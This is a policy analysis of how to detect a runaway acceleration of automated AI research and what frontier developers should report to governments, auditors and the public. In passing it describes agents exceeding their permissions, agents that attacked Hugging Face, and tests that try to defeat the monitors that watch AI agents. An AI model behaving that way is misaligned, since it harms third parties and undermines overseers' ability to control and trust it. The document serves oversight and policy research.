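Counting language papers leaves out relevant research from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring language model research by OpenAI's staff and compute. The growth rates they give imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below 1, whereas counting papers gives an *r* above 1.

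Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high because they come from years when compute grew quickly, and some software advances help only in large training runs. The equation may also fail, since economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year.

The table shows how much *r* matters for lead time. It keeps *β* at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

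| *r* | Pace doubles after | Pace is ten times after | Time left after six months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17 months | 31 months | 8 months |
| 1.39 | 9.5 months | 17 months | Under 2 months |
| 1.9 | 5 months | 9 months | None |

The starting pace is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold a year, for initial training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all software advances together. The paper uses threefold a year in its own calculations. At that rate, software doubles every 7.6 months, and every period in the first two columns would be about two-thirds longer. At tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, and the periods would be a fifth shorter.

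### How long an alarm takes to sound

These examples assume six months of data. A simple alarm on the ECI shows what the delay would depend on, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year and models' scores vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds fall within 2 points of it. The alarm sounds when a model scores 4 points above the trend.

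If the pace suddenly doubles, the index gains an extra 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and reaches the alarm line after about 3 months. If the pace rises by only 30%, the index gains an extra 4.5 points a year and reaches the line after about 11 months. Scatter can trigger the alarm somewhat earlier or later.

Lowering the line from 4 points to 2 halves both delays but causes more false alarms. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a model lands more than 4 points above an unchanged trend about 2% of the time and more than 2 points above it about 16% of the time. With 12 independent readings a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 24% with the 4-point line and 87% with the 2-point line.

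Which error is worse depends on what the alarm triggers. A request for more data is a small burden, so officials can make several unnecessary ones without much harm. An order to stop training is far more disruptive, and officials who issued one after a false alarm might be ignored the next time. A compromise is to act only when two models in a row exceed the lower line. That would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time, but the observer has to wait for the second model.

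In the growth model the pace rises gradually, so the delay is harder to see. If the index sped up in step with the model, the 4-point alarm would go off after about nine months, leaving roughly eight months before the pace reaches ten times. The 2-point alarm would go off after about seven months, leaving roughly ten. An observer who waits for a doubling and then collects six months of data would have less than two months left. The alarms give more warning because they add up small gains from the beginning.

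That advantage depends on two conditions. The observer has to fix the trend line beforehand, because a line redrawn to fit each new model would bend upwards and hide the acceleration. A new model also has to be available to score at the right time. An outsider who waits for public releases could lose several of those months, and even quarterly reports could cause a delay of up to three months.

### What could slow the loop down

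AI research needs both researchers and chips for experiments, and automation adds only researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate how much compute matters from AI companies' spending. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes, and compute's share is about two-thirds. Under one standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, this cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. Progress would then slow down, and each doubling in Chan and colleagues' example would take about 1.5 times as long as the one before.

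Even so, research could speed up sharply at first. On the same assumption, research effort rises with the cube root of the number of researchers, so a thousand times as many researchers would multiply it by ten. A company that employs two thousand researchers would get about that increase from two million automated ones, the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a sudden change that leaves officials little time.

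*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which fixed compute limits progress however many researchers a company adds. If labour *L* and compute *K* are both 1 today and carry equal weight, the pace relative to today's is

(½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

A more negative *ρ* (rho) means that extra labour makes up less well for missing compute. With *K* still at 1 and unlimited labour, the formula gives a maximum of (½)^(1/*ρ*). This is 32 at *ρ* = −0.2, close to the post's figure of about 30, but only 4 at *ρ* = −0.5. Epoch AI, quoted in the post, says it knows of no good estimate for *ρ*, so a compute bottleneck could allow a drastic acceleration or hardly any.

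How much time a warning would leave depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, compute will limit them much less. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, but some discoveries work only at scale.

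Training runs of three months or more could also limit the speed of a takeoff, since the third doubling in the 17-month example takes only 2.6 months. If every doubling required a new run, the curve would start to flatten at about month eight, before the pace had doubled. A company could partly avoid this limit by improving a model it has already trained. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting shorter. It is unclear how much either method could help.

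Tasks that AI can't do would also slow research. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that an intelligence explosion could still happen if automation advances quickly enough, but they know of no good data on which tasks AI will still be unable to do.

Some researchers expect data to be the limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the view of Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, that research skills such as designing experiments take real-world experience to learn, and that the need for data from such experience will slow an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects companies to spend enough money to overcome the problem. This data may be easier to get in AI research than in most fields, because an agent can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the result improved.

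Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that waste and repetition will grow as companies put more agents on a problem, making progress closer to linear than explosive. Agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval showed this kind of repetition, rerunning almost identical experiments. Thorstad (2024) objects more generally in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions its defenders haven't adequately supported. The wide intervals around *r* suggest that his objection is still reasonable.

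An intelligence explosion inside a company may also take time to affect the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to advance rapidly first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. If the resulting systems needed large amounts of data or long trial and error to learn other fields, governments would have extra time even after a late warning. They would have much less if the systems could learn new fields from a few examples.

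### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

While people still do part of the research, *r* alone can't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the whole loop, in which better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research improves the software. They ask whether the loop would keep speeding up progress without more staff or training compute.

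They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Anthropic staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when productivity gains were still hard to detect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. The 9% figure is probably too high, because staff tend to exaggerate and their labour is only one input to research.

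This is evidence that an explosion had not begun, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse that conclusion. Replacing threefold yearly progress with the tenfold figure from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

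METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Each additional ECI point also probably helps researchers more than the last, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October is weak evidence in the same direction.

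A real acceleration may also stop by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. An alarm based on the ECI would go off during such a spurt as well as at the start of an explosion.

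### What could leave less time

In the 17-month example, research is still moving at today's pace on the day AI takes over all of it. A company would probably have sped up well before then, as Anthropic apparently has, and a sudden increase in the number of researchers could speed it up again. Research might therefore already be moving at several times today's pace at the model's starting point.

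The model also treats a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers. But one brilliant researcher may see what a huge number of mediocre ones would miss. If so, Chan and colleagues point out, better systems would add more to research than the model accounts for. Most estimates of *r* also leave out advances made after initial training, including better tools, which is another reason the true value might be higher.

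Compute doesn't have to stay fixed either. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software one, but it is already under way inside AI companies. Local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, might restrain it.

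Even a cautious forecast can leave little time. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes a range of outcomes from automated research. At the low end, noticeably better models arrive every one to two months, compared with every three to four months when the essay appeared in February 2026. At the high end, superintelligence arrives within a few months to a couple of years. According to the essay, an outcome between the two is most likely. A testing body that needs three months to examine a model would fall behind even at the low end.

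### Why early evidence may not settle the question

Experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much time is left. In July 2025, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a workshop on automated AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants often talked past each other because they had different theories of how automation would proceed.

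In one theory, AI takes over more and more of the research, each gain brings the next one sooner, and progress explodes. In a second, automation grows in the same way, but the gains are too small to keep the acceleration going, and it fizzles out. In a third, which applies Amdahl's law from computing, the tasks AI can't do set the overall pace. In a fourth, the "expanding pie", people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may then be very fast, but people remain central to it.

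All of these theories fit a period in which AI does more of the work and research speeds up. If AI makes half of all research tasks almost instantaneous and never manages the other half, the pace levels off at twice the original. An observer who measures 1.9 times the original pace can't tell from that number whether progress is about to level off or is on its way to ten times. A pace of three times would rule out a limit of two, but on the 17-month curve reaching it takes almost four more months, nearly half of the time remaining.

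Later evidence may not settle the argument either, because people on both sides can explain results they didn't expect. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. Similarly, if AI automates more tasks, a sceptic can answer that these were the easiest to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

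Participants still thought indicators were well worth collecting. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. AI can't do all of the research until it can do the tasks at the top, and there may be little data on those until shortly before full automation. When the report came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. InnovationEval has since begun to test AI's ability to come up with ideas. As a partial solution, the report suggests measuring how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next.

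Experiments might reduce the disagreement sooner than waiting would. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would show how much a shortage of chips holds research back. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The most informative experiments would test whether a discovery still works in a frontier training run, but only a few companies have enough compute to do that.

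## What should developers report, and to whom?

Developers hold much of the data that could narrow the disagreement about lead time, but they publish it unevenly. Toner and colleagues give several reasons: some figures are hard to measure and a company gains little by collecting them, others are commercially sensitive, and a company may prefer to release the ones that impress investors. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists three things that no frontier developer reports systematically: the share of its research that AI has automated, the compute it gives to AI-directed experiments, and how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's own ideas.

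Reporting appeals to people who disagree about other kinds of regulation. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, currently opposes safety standards for frontier developers because he doubts that policymakers could design them well. Yet Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes him and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that transparency "is the key to making AI go well". Unlike a safety standard, a reporting rule doesn't require policymakers to specify what is safe, only what officials need to know.

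### What the proposals ask for

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of what to report about models that a company uses itself. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. If the rule covered only unreleased models, the company could stop reporting on a model the day it was released, though the model might still be writing the company's training code.

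The list has four categories. Under capabilities, the developer reports how its internal models relate to its released ones, where their abilities differ, and how they score on tests of AI research. It also reports what share of its own AI use goes to internal models. Under usage, it reports what tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them (seconds or days, for example), and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Safety mitigations include monitoring and the developer's attempts to defeat its own monitoring, for instance by training a model to fool the monitor. Governance covers forbidden uses, which staff have access, and what the developer will do if it sees worrying behaviour.

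For a company that won't answer everything, they would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it use?
- How many changes to the training pipeline do human experts review?

These are sensible questions about whether an internal model is safe to use, but they are much less useful for detecting a takeoff. A company could answer all four honestly during an intelligence explosion, and the only hint of it might be a widening gap between the company's internal and public models.

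The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues starts from what policymakers need to know. To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, they need data on what limits progress and on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. These data would help estimate *r*. To detect the onset, they need to know what share of research contributions AI produces and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. To understand the risk of losing control, they need to know how a company decides to widen its internal use of AI, where AI influences major decisions, and what has gone wrong.

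These purposes require different reporting schedules. A careful study once a year might be enough to estimate *r*. Detecting the onset takes frequent measurements made the same way each time, and developers should report serious incidents without waiting for the next scheduled report.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, made its proposals after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), IFP presents its 23 proposals as "low-regret", meaning they should be worth adopting even if automated research turns out to be harmless.

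Some of IFP's requests are unusually specific. It wants companies to compare how much compute they use for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people, and to break down each model's progress by source, such as longer training, better algorithms and better data. Such a breakdown would have helped resolve the dispute over whether AI or higher spending caused Anthropic's acceleration.

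The table compares the main items. A dash means that a proposal doesn't list the item, not that its authors oppose it.

| Item | Charnock and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | IFP | Toner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that the company delegates to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Division of compute or research spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on tests of AI research | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
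| Gap between internal and public models | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Pace of progress | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causes of progress, or limits on it | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Human review of AI's work | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Safeguards and risk procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Which staff can use internal models | Yes | – | – | – |
| Documents that set out how a model should behave | – | – | Yes | – |

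All four proposals include reporting on the work that companies delegate to AI and how they divide their resources, and two of the three gaps RAND identifies are in these areas. The proposals differ more over whether reporting should be compulsory. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making standardised reports mandatory. IFP would have Congress require companies to disclose their risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Figures on capabilities and automation would stay voluntary, so a company could lawfully stop publishing its automation figures just as they became alarming.

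Some CSET workshop participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over what staff tell officials, and could keep outdated indicators in law. They suggest using informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships where possible. This is a good reason to keep a mandatory list short, but a weaker reason to have no list, because a law could require a few figures every quarter without regulating other conversations.

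### Who should receive what

IFP generally prefers publication, with exceptions for especially sensitive material. Toner and colleagues suggest general reports for the public and detailed ones for the government. Charnock and colleagues also propose a public summary, but would send the details to regulators and independent evaluators. The best recipient for each item depends on who can use it and what harm could follow if others saw it.

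The public should get broad capability results for internal models, an outline of the safeguards, the list of forbidden uses and the documents that describe how models should behave. Outside experts can then find mistakes the company missed, and people who must defend against a new ability can start preparing. Transformer argues that if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. Companies haven't always published even basic results on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests.

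A public summary need not go far beyond what companies already disclose. For example, Anthropic said that its staff had widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues point out that, before any release, Anthropic also published detailed benchmark results for the model and described its leap in hacking ability.

Developers should tell governments in confidence how they divide their compute, what role AI plays in major decisions and what results their new internal models achieve. Officials need these figures for each named company, because an industry average wouldn't show them which company to question. Publishing the figures could reveal a large training run to competitors long before its result appears. Charnock and colleagues would also consider keeping confidential the share of training-pipeline changes that people review, since a low figure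 could reveal a weakness in the company's oversight.

Developers should report the details of their monitoring systems, and the results of attempts to defeat them, to auditors. Auditors have the skill to judge this material, and publishing it would show attackers, and possibly the models themselves, how to avoid being caught. Charnock and colleagues distinguish such safeguards from the methods a company uses to train good behaviour. A company can usually describe its training methods without revealing how to get past a particular monitor.

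Some figures matter to the public but are sensitive for a single company. The industry-wide totals suggested in Chan and colleagues' paper on metrics suit these figures. For example, a government could publish how much compute the whole industry gives to AI research agents.

Totals have two weaknesses when there are only a few companies. If four companies use equal amounts of compute for research agents and one doubles its use, the total rises by only 25%, so a sharp change at one company looks like modest growth everywhere. A total can also fail to protect secrets. If it covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. A government should therefore keep the separate figures and publish the total only if enough companies contribute.

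Some recipients can also get information later than others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors and regulators could learn immediately which family an internal model belongs to, while the public could learn after a short delay. Foreign governments may need some of the information too. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incidents and agree on norms for reporting early-warning indicators.

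### Fixed dates or events

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

Fixed reporting dates are easy to enforce, because an official can see when a report is late. If companies report only when something happens, an official who hears nothing can't tell whether nothing happened or someone failed to report it. Regular reports also catch gradual change. A company whose agents take on 5% more work each month might never regard any one month's increase as significant, though the total increase over a year is about 80%.

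Fixed reporting dates can delay important information. If a company starts using a much better model the day after it files a report, officials may not hear about it for almost three months. That delay would take up more than a sixth of the 17 months in the example from Chan and colleagues' growth model.

Event reports are faster but rely on the developer to decide what counts as an event. Charnock and colleagues take one approach from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, based on the safety case, which is a developer's argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer reports again whenever a change undermines that argument, and the length of the report depends on how much the risk has grown. Charnock and colleagues would also require a report on every new kind of sensitive use, even if the developer thinks its safety case already covers it. They acknowledge that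 companies might rush their reports if they have to file them often.

The best triggers for early-warning reports are probably events that leave little room for judgment, such as the first internal use of a new model or a score above a threshold that officials set beforehand. Vaguer triggers are easier to dispute. IFP describes a bill, introduced in Congress in June 2026, that would require reports on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate" AI research without prompting. A company whose research is going 1.3 times as fast could argue that the speedup isn't material or that people caused it.

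Incidents need shorter deadlines, and existing and proposed rules set them at between 24 hours and 15 days. How well a deadline works depends heavily on when it starts. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Until OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it couldn't warn other possible targets about them. A short deadline is therefore of little use unless the company also monitors its agents closely.

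### A quarterly report from an invented developer

Suppose that Larkfield AI, an invented company, sends a government this confidential report at the end of September.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Best internal model's score on a capability index | 160 | 166 |
| Best released model's score on the same index | 158 | 159 |
| Research tasks that AI finished without human help | 20% | 35% |
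| AI agents' share of research compute | 10% | 20% |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 1 million | 4 million |
| Changes to the training pipeline | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of those changes that a human expert reviewed | 90% | 60% |
| Incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions | 1 | 3 |

The clearest warning is that the number of changes nobody reviewed grew tenfold, from 100 in the second quarter to 1,000 in the third. This happened even though experts reviewed more changes, 1,500 compared with 900. The report doesn't show whether this was dangerous, because the unreviewed changes might all have been trivial.

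The gap between Larkfield's internal and released models is also informative. Measured against progress of 15 index points a year, it has grown from less than two months to between five and six, so someone testing only the company's products would be that far behind. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that research has sped up, though, because the company may have postponed a release.

The internal score rose 6 points, while a normal quarter would bring a little under 4. If each score varies by about 2 points around the trend, the difference between two scores varies by nearly 3, so the extra 2 points could easily be chance rather than an acceleration. A third quarterly score would help show which it is, as would repeating the test on both models.

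More chips could explain much of any real speed-up. Larkfield's agents worked four times as many hours, but their share of research compute only doubled. If an hour of agent work uses as much compute as before, the company's total research compute must also have doubled. An official could check this by asking the company for the total.

The two remaining rows are weaker evidence than they seem. As with OpenAI's success rates, AI may have done better only because staff gave it easier tasks. Incidents tripled, but the rate fell from 1 to 0.75 per million hours of agent work. There were too few incidents for either change to show whether the agents are becoming safer. An official would learn more by asking for a random sample of the 1,000 unreviewed changes.

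### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry most about trade secrets. IFP replies that frontier developers in the United States and China probably already understand most of the general technical measures it wants published. It adds that developers used to publish such information routinely. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how training compute and data affect capability. For figures about a particular company, IFP argues that the public interest outweighs commercial concerns, though it would make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack.

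Charnock and colleagues make the more practical proposal that companies report relative figures. A company could say that its agents used three times as much compute as in the first quarter without giving the number of chips. This would protect much confidential information, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that it wouldn't satisfy every company.

Reports could help spies even if competitors never see them. Sarma and colleagues note that AI research systems have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. A detailed report of where a company uses these agents would help such an attacker choose a target. Officials can reduce this risk by asking how widely a company uses agents and for what, without asking for the names of systems or the design of its defences.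 They would still have to protect the reports.

Disclosure could also encourage a race. If one company announces that it has moved much of its compute to automated research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting such figures confidentially for this reason, though they consider the overall risk minimal. Secrecy can encourage a race too, because a company that can't see its competitors' progress may assume they are far ahead. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so it seems safer to send the figures most likely to provoke a race only to governments and auditors.

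The cost to smaller firms is easier to limit. Chan and colleagues think the stronger requirements are most justified for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would then have nothing to file. For companies that must report, Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the companies list their internal models and set up the reporting process. Their claim that later reports would cost little is plausible, but they haven't estimated the cost in money or staff.

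Once a figure affects how officials treat a company, its staff have a reason to improve the figure rather than what it measures. Larkfield could raise its review rate from 60% to 95% by telling experts to approve changes after a glance. It could also combine many small changes into a few large ones. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask how a company reviews changes as well as how many it reviews, and see a case for tracking the defects that reviewers find. Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, since a rushed review should leave more errors for someone to find later.

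Disclosure requirements may lead companies to stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. A company that never tries to defeat its own monitoring has no embarrassing result to report. Confidential reports reduce this incentive but don't remove it, because a regulator may still act on a bad result. One remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure, so that a company can't improve its report by skipping the test.

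### Letting outsiders use the models

One proposal goes beyond reports. When a developer starts using a model internally, it would also have to offer the model to researchers at competing developers. The main purpose is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research.

Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best data for training chemistry models. If the first company keeps its model to itself, it can use the model to catch up in chemistry. If both companies have the model, the second can combine it with its better data and stay ahead. The first company then gains less from building a superior research tool, so it may invest less in the next one. The rule wouldn't need a regulator to decide which models are dangerous. If it also covered independent evaluators, they could test a new model while its developer was starting to use it.

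Access to a developer's newest model would let outsiders measure its capability themselves, without waiting for its release or trusting the developer's scores. They still couldn't see how much of the developer's research the model was doing, or how the developer divided its compute.

The rule could also backfire. Companies that had fallen behind would get a better research tool, so overall AI progress might speed up at first, and having more companies near the frontier would make it harder to agree on a later slowdown. To get around the rule, a developer could offer competitors a weakened version or charge an absurdly high price. Coding models also earn a lot from customers, so companies would keep improving them despite the rule. Finally, each additional user of a model with Astra's hacking skills could misuse it or lose control of it.

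### Opening the research itself

AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let the public see almost everything. It assumes that the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development, and that each government could verify the other's compliance by inspecting its data centres. Some data centres would only run approved models for customers. Companies would do their research in others, where monitors would record what happened.

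In the research centres, code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into a record that anyone could ask to see. The models and some training data would stay sealed. The public would also get a copy of any information that leaves a centre. To make theft harder, the plan limits this outgoing information to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief who could use the whole connection could still remove a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days, so somebody would also have to check what was being sent.

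An observer in this system would hardly need quarterly reports. Independent researchers could follow a training run as it happened and check the evidence behind a company's claim that a model was safe. Governments would depend less on advice from employees of the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their competitors would soon see any discovery.

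Sharing discoveries is also the plan's main drawback, because a secret project could use them. Its authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, and 47% if inspectors from both countries worked inside the research centres and published edited reports instead. If researchers had to stay inside and couldn't contact anyone outside, the figure might be 14%. The authors say they aren't security experts, so these numbers mainly show how they see the trade-off. They prefer full openness because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

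They also expect opposition from leading companies and parts of the US government, and concede that companies might avoid safety research with embarrassing results if they couldn't keep those results private. The plan requires more trust in inspection than the United States and China have established so far. The filtered version is closer to what governments could try domestically, since METR's work at Anthropic already followed a similar pattern. The main difference is that Anthropic decided what METR had to leave out, while the plan would give that decision to the inspecting governments.

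## How can outsiders check what developers report?

An official who received Larkfield's report couldn't tell from the report alone whether its figures were right. Larkfield chose what to count as a task that AI finished without human help, and it did the counting itself. It could also gain from an error in either direction, since a low figure might keep regulators away and a high one might attract investors. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads has the same weakness.

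Alan Chan, lead author of the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, told journalists at a Washington briefing that month that models used inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and may run without safeguards (Gioino, *We can't trust them completely*, 2026). The test results that developers publish before a release may therefore not reflect how they have been using the model, so even accurate scores could give outsiders a false idea of the risk.

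### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's scores. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* describes August 2024 agreements that let a US government institute test both companies' new models before and after release. Britain's AI Safety Institute had already tested one of Anthropic's models before its release.

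METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much access an outside tester can get. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before METR published it. METR disclosed the approval at the top of the summary, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI's review had changed anything.

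A test like this can catch a developer that misjudges or misstates a model's abilities. A tester could check the score of 166 that Larkfield reported for its best internal model, but not the claim that AI finished 35% of research tasks without help.

Companies have also let outsiders attack their safeguards. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks testing. Such tests find flaws that the company's engineers overlooked, but don't show whether the company fixes them properly after the testers leave.

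### Auditing a whole company

Auditors can check more than testers because they read internal records and interview staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR could then compare the company's argument with evidence that the public couldn't see. An auditor can still miss anything that nobody wrote down, and the company usually decides which documents to hand over.

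How much an audit proves depends on how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear how much a given audit proves. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and unreleased models. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could detect | What they could miss |
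|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents, some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of a model's internals, samples of training logs, compute records, staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
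| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, using tamper-evident records, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

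The three levels differ in how an auditor could check Larkfield's claim that experts reviewed 60% of the changes to its training pipeline. A level 1 auditor would probably read the review policy and ask whether staff follow it. At level 2, the auditor could look up a random sample of 200 of the quarter's 2,500 changes. If experts had reviewed 120 of them, the true share would probably lie within about 7 percentage points of 60%. A sample of this size would therefore expose a company that had reviewed only 40%. At level 3, the auditor could follow the reviews as they happened and notice if experts were approving changes after only a glance.

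Level 2 is probably the minimum for early warning of a takeoff, because an auditor at level 1 has no compute records and learns little about internal use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought that level 2 would be feasible by mid-year, and that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investments in those two levels began soon.

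Audits, like tests, go out of date when a company changes a model or gives it new permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors could examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, check training runs and incidents as they occur, and use automatic monitoring for the systems that change fastest.

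### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still worry about getting the next contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries have had recurring problems when companies chose their own auditors. Some professions consider a firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation.

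Outside funding seems easier to find than qualified people. If an audit at one of the higher levels costs $5 million a year, auditing five companies would cost $25 million a year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a company that disliked a report couldn't cut METR's income, but it could refuse access the next time. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by recommending that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason.

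### Inspectors in power plants and banks

Some industries have examiners who work on site all year. Chan and colleagues suggest US nuclear and bank regulators as models for AI, and Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each nuclear power plant. They have offices there and can enter almost any part of the plant without notice, watch the control room, and read the records of faults and repairs. The commission moves them to another site after some years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. If they find a serious breach, the commission can fine the operator or order a shutdown.

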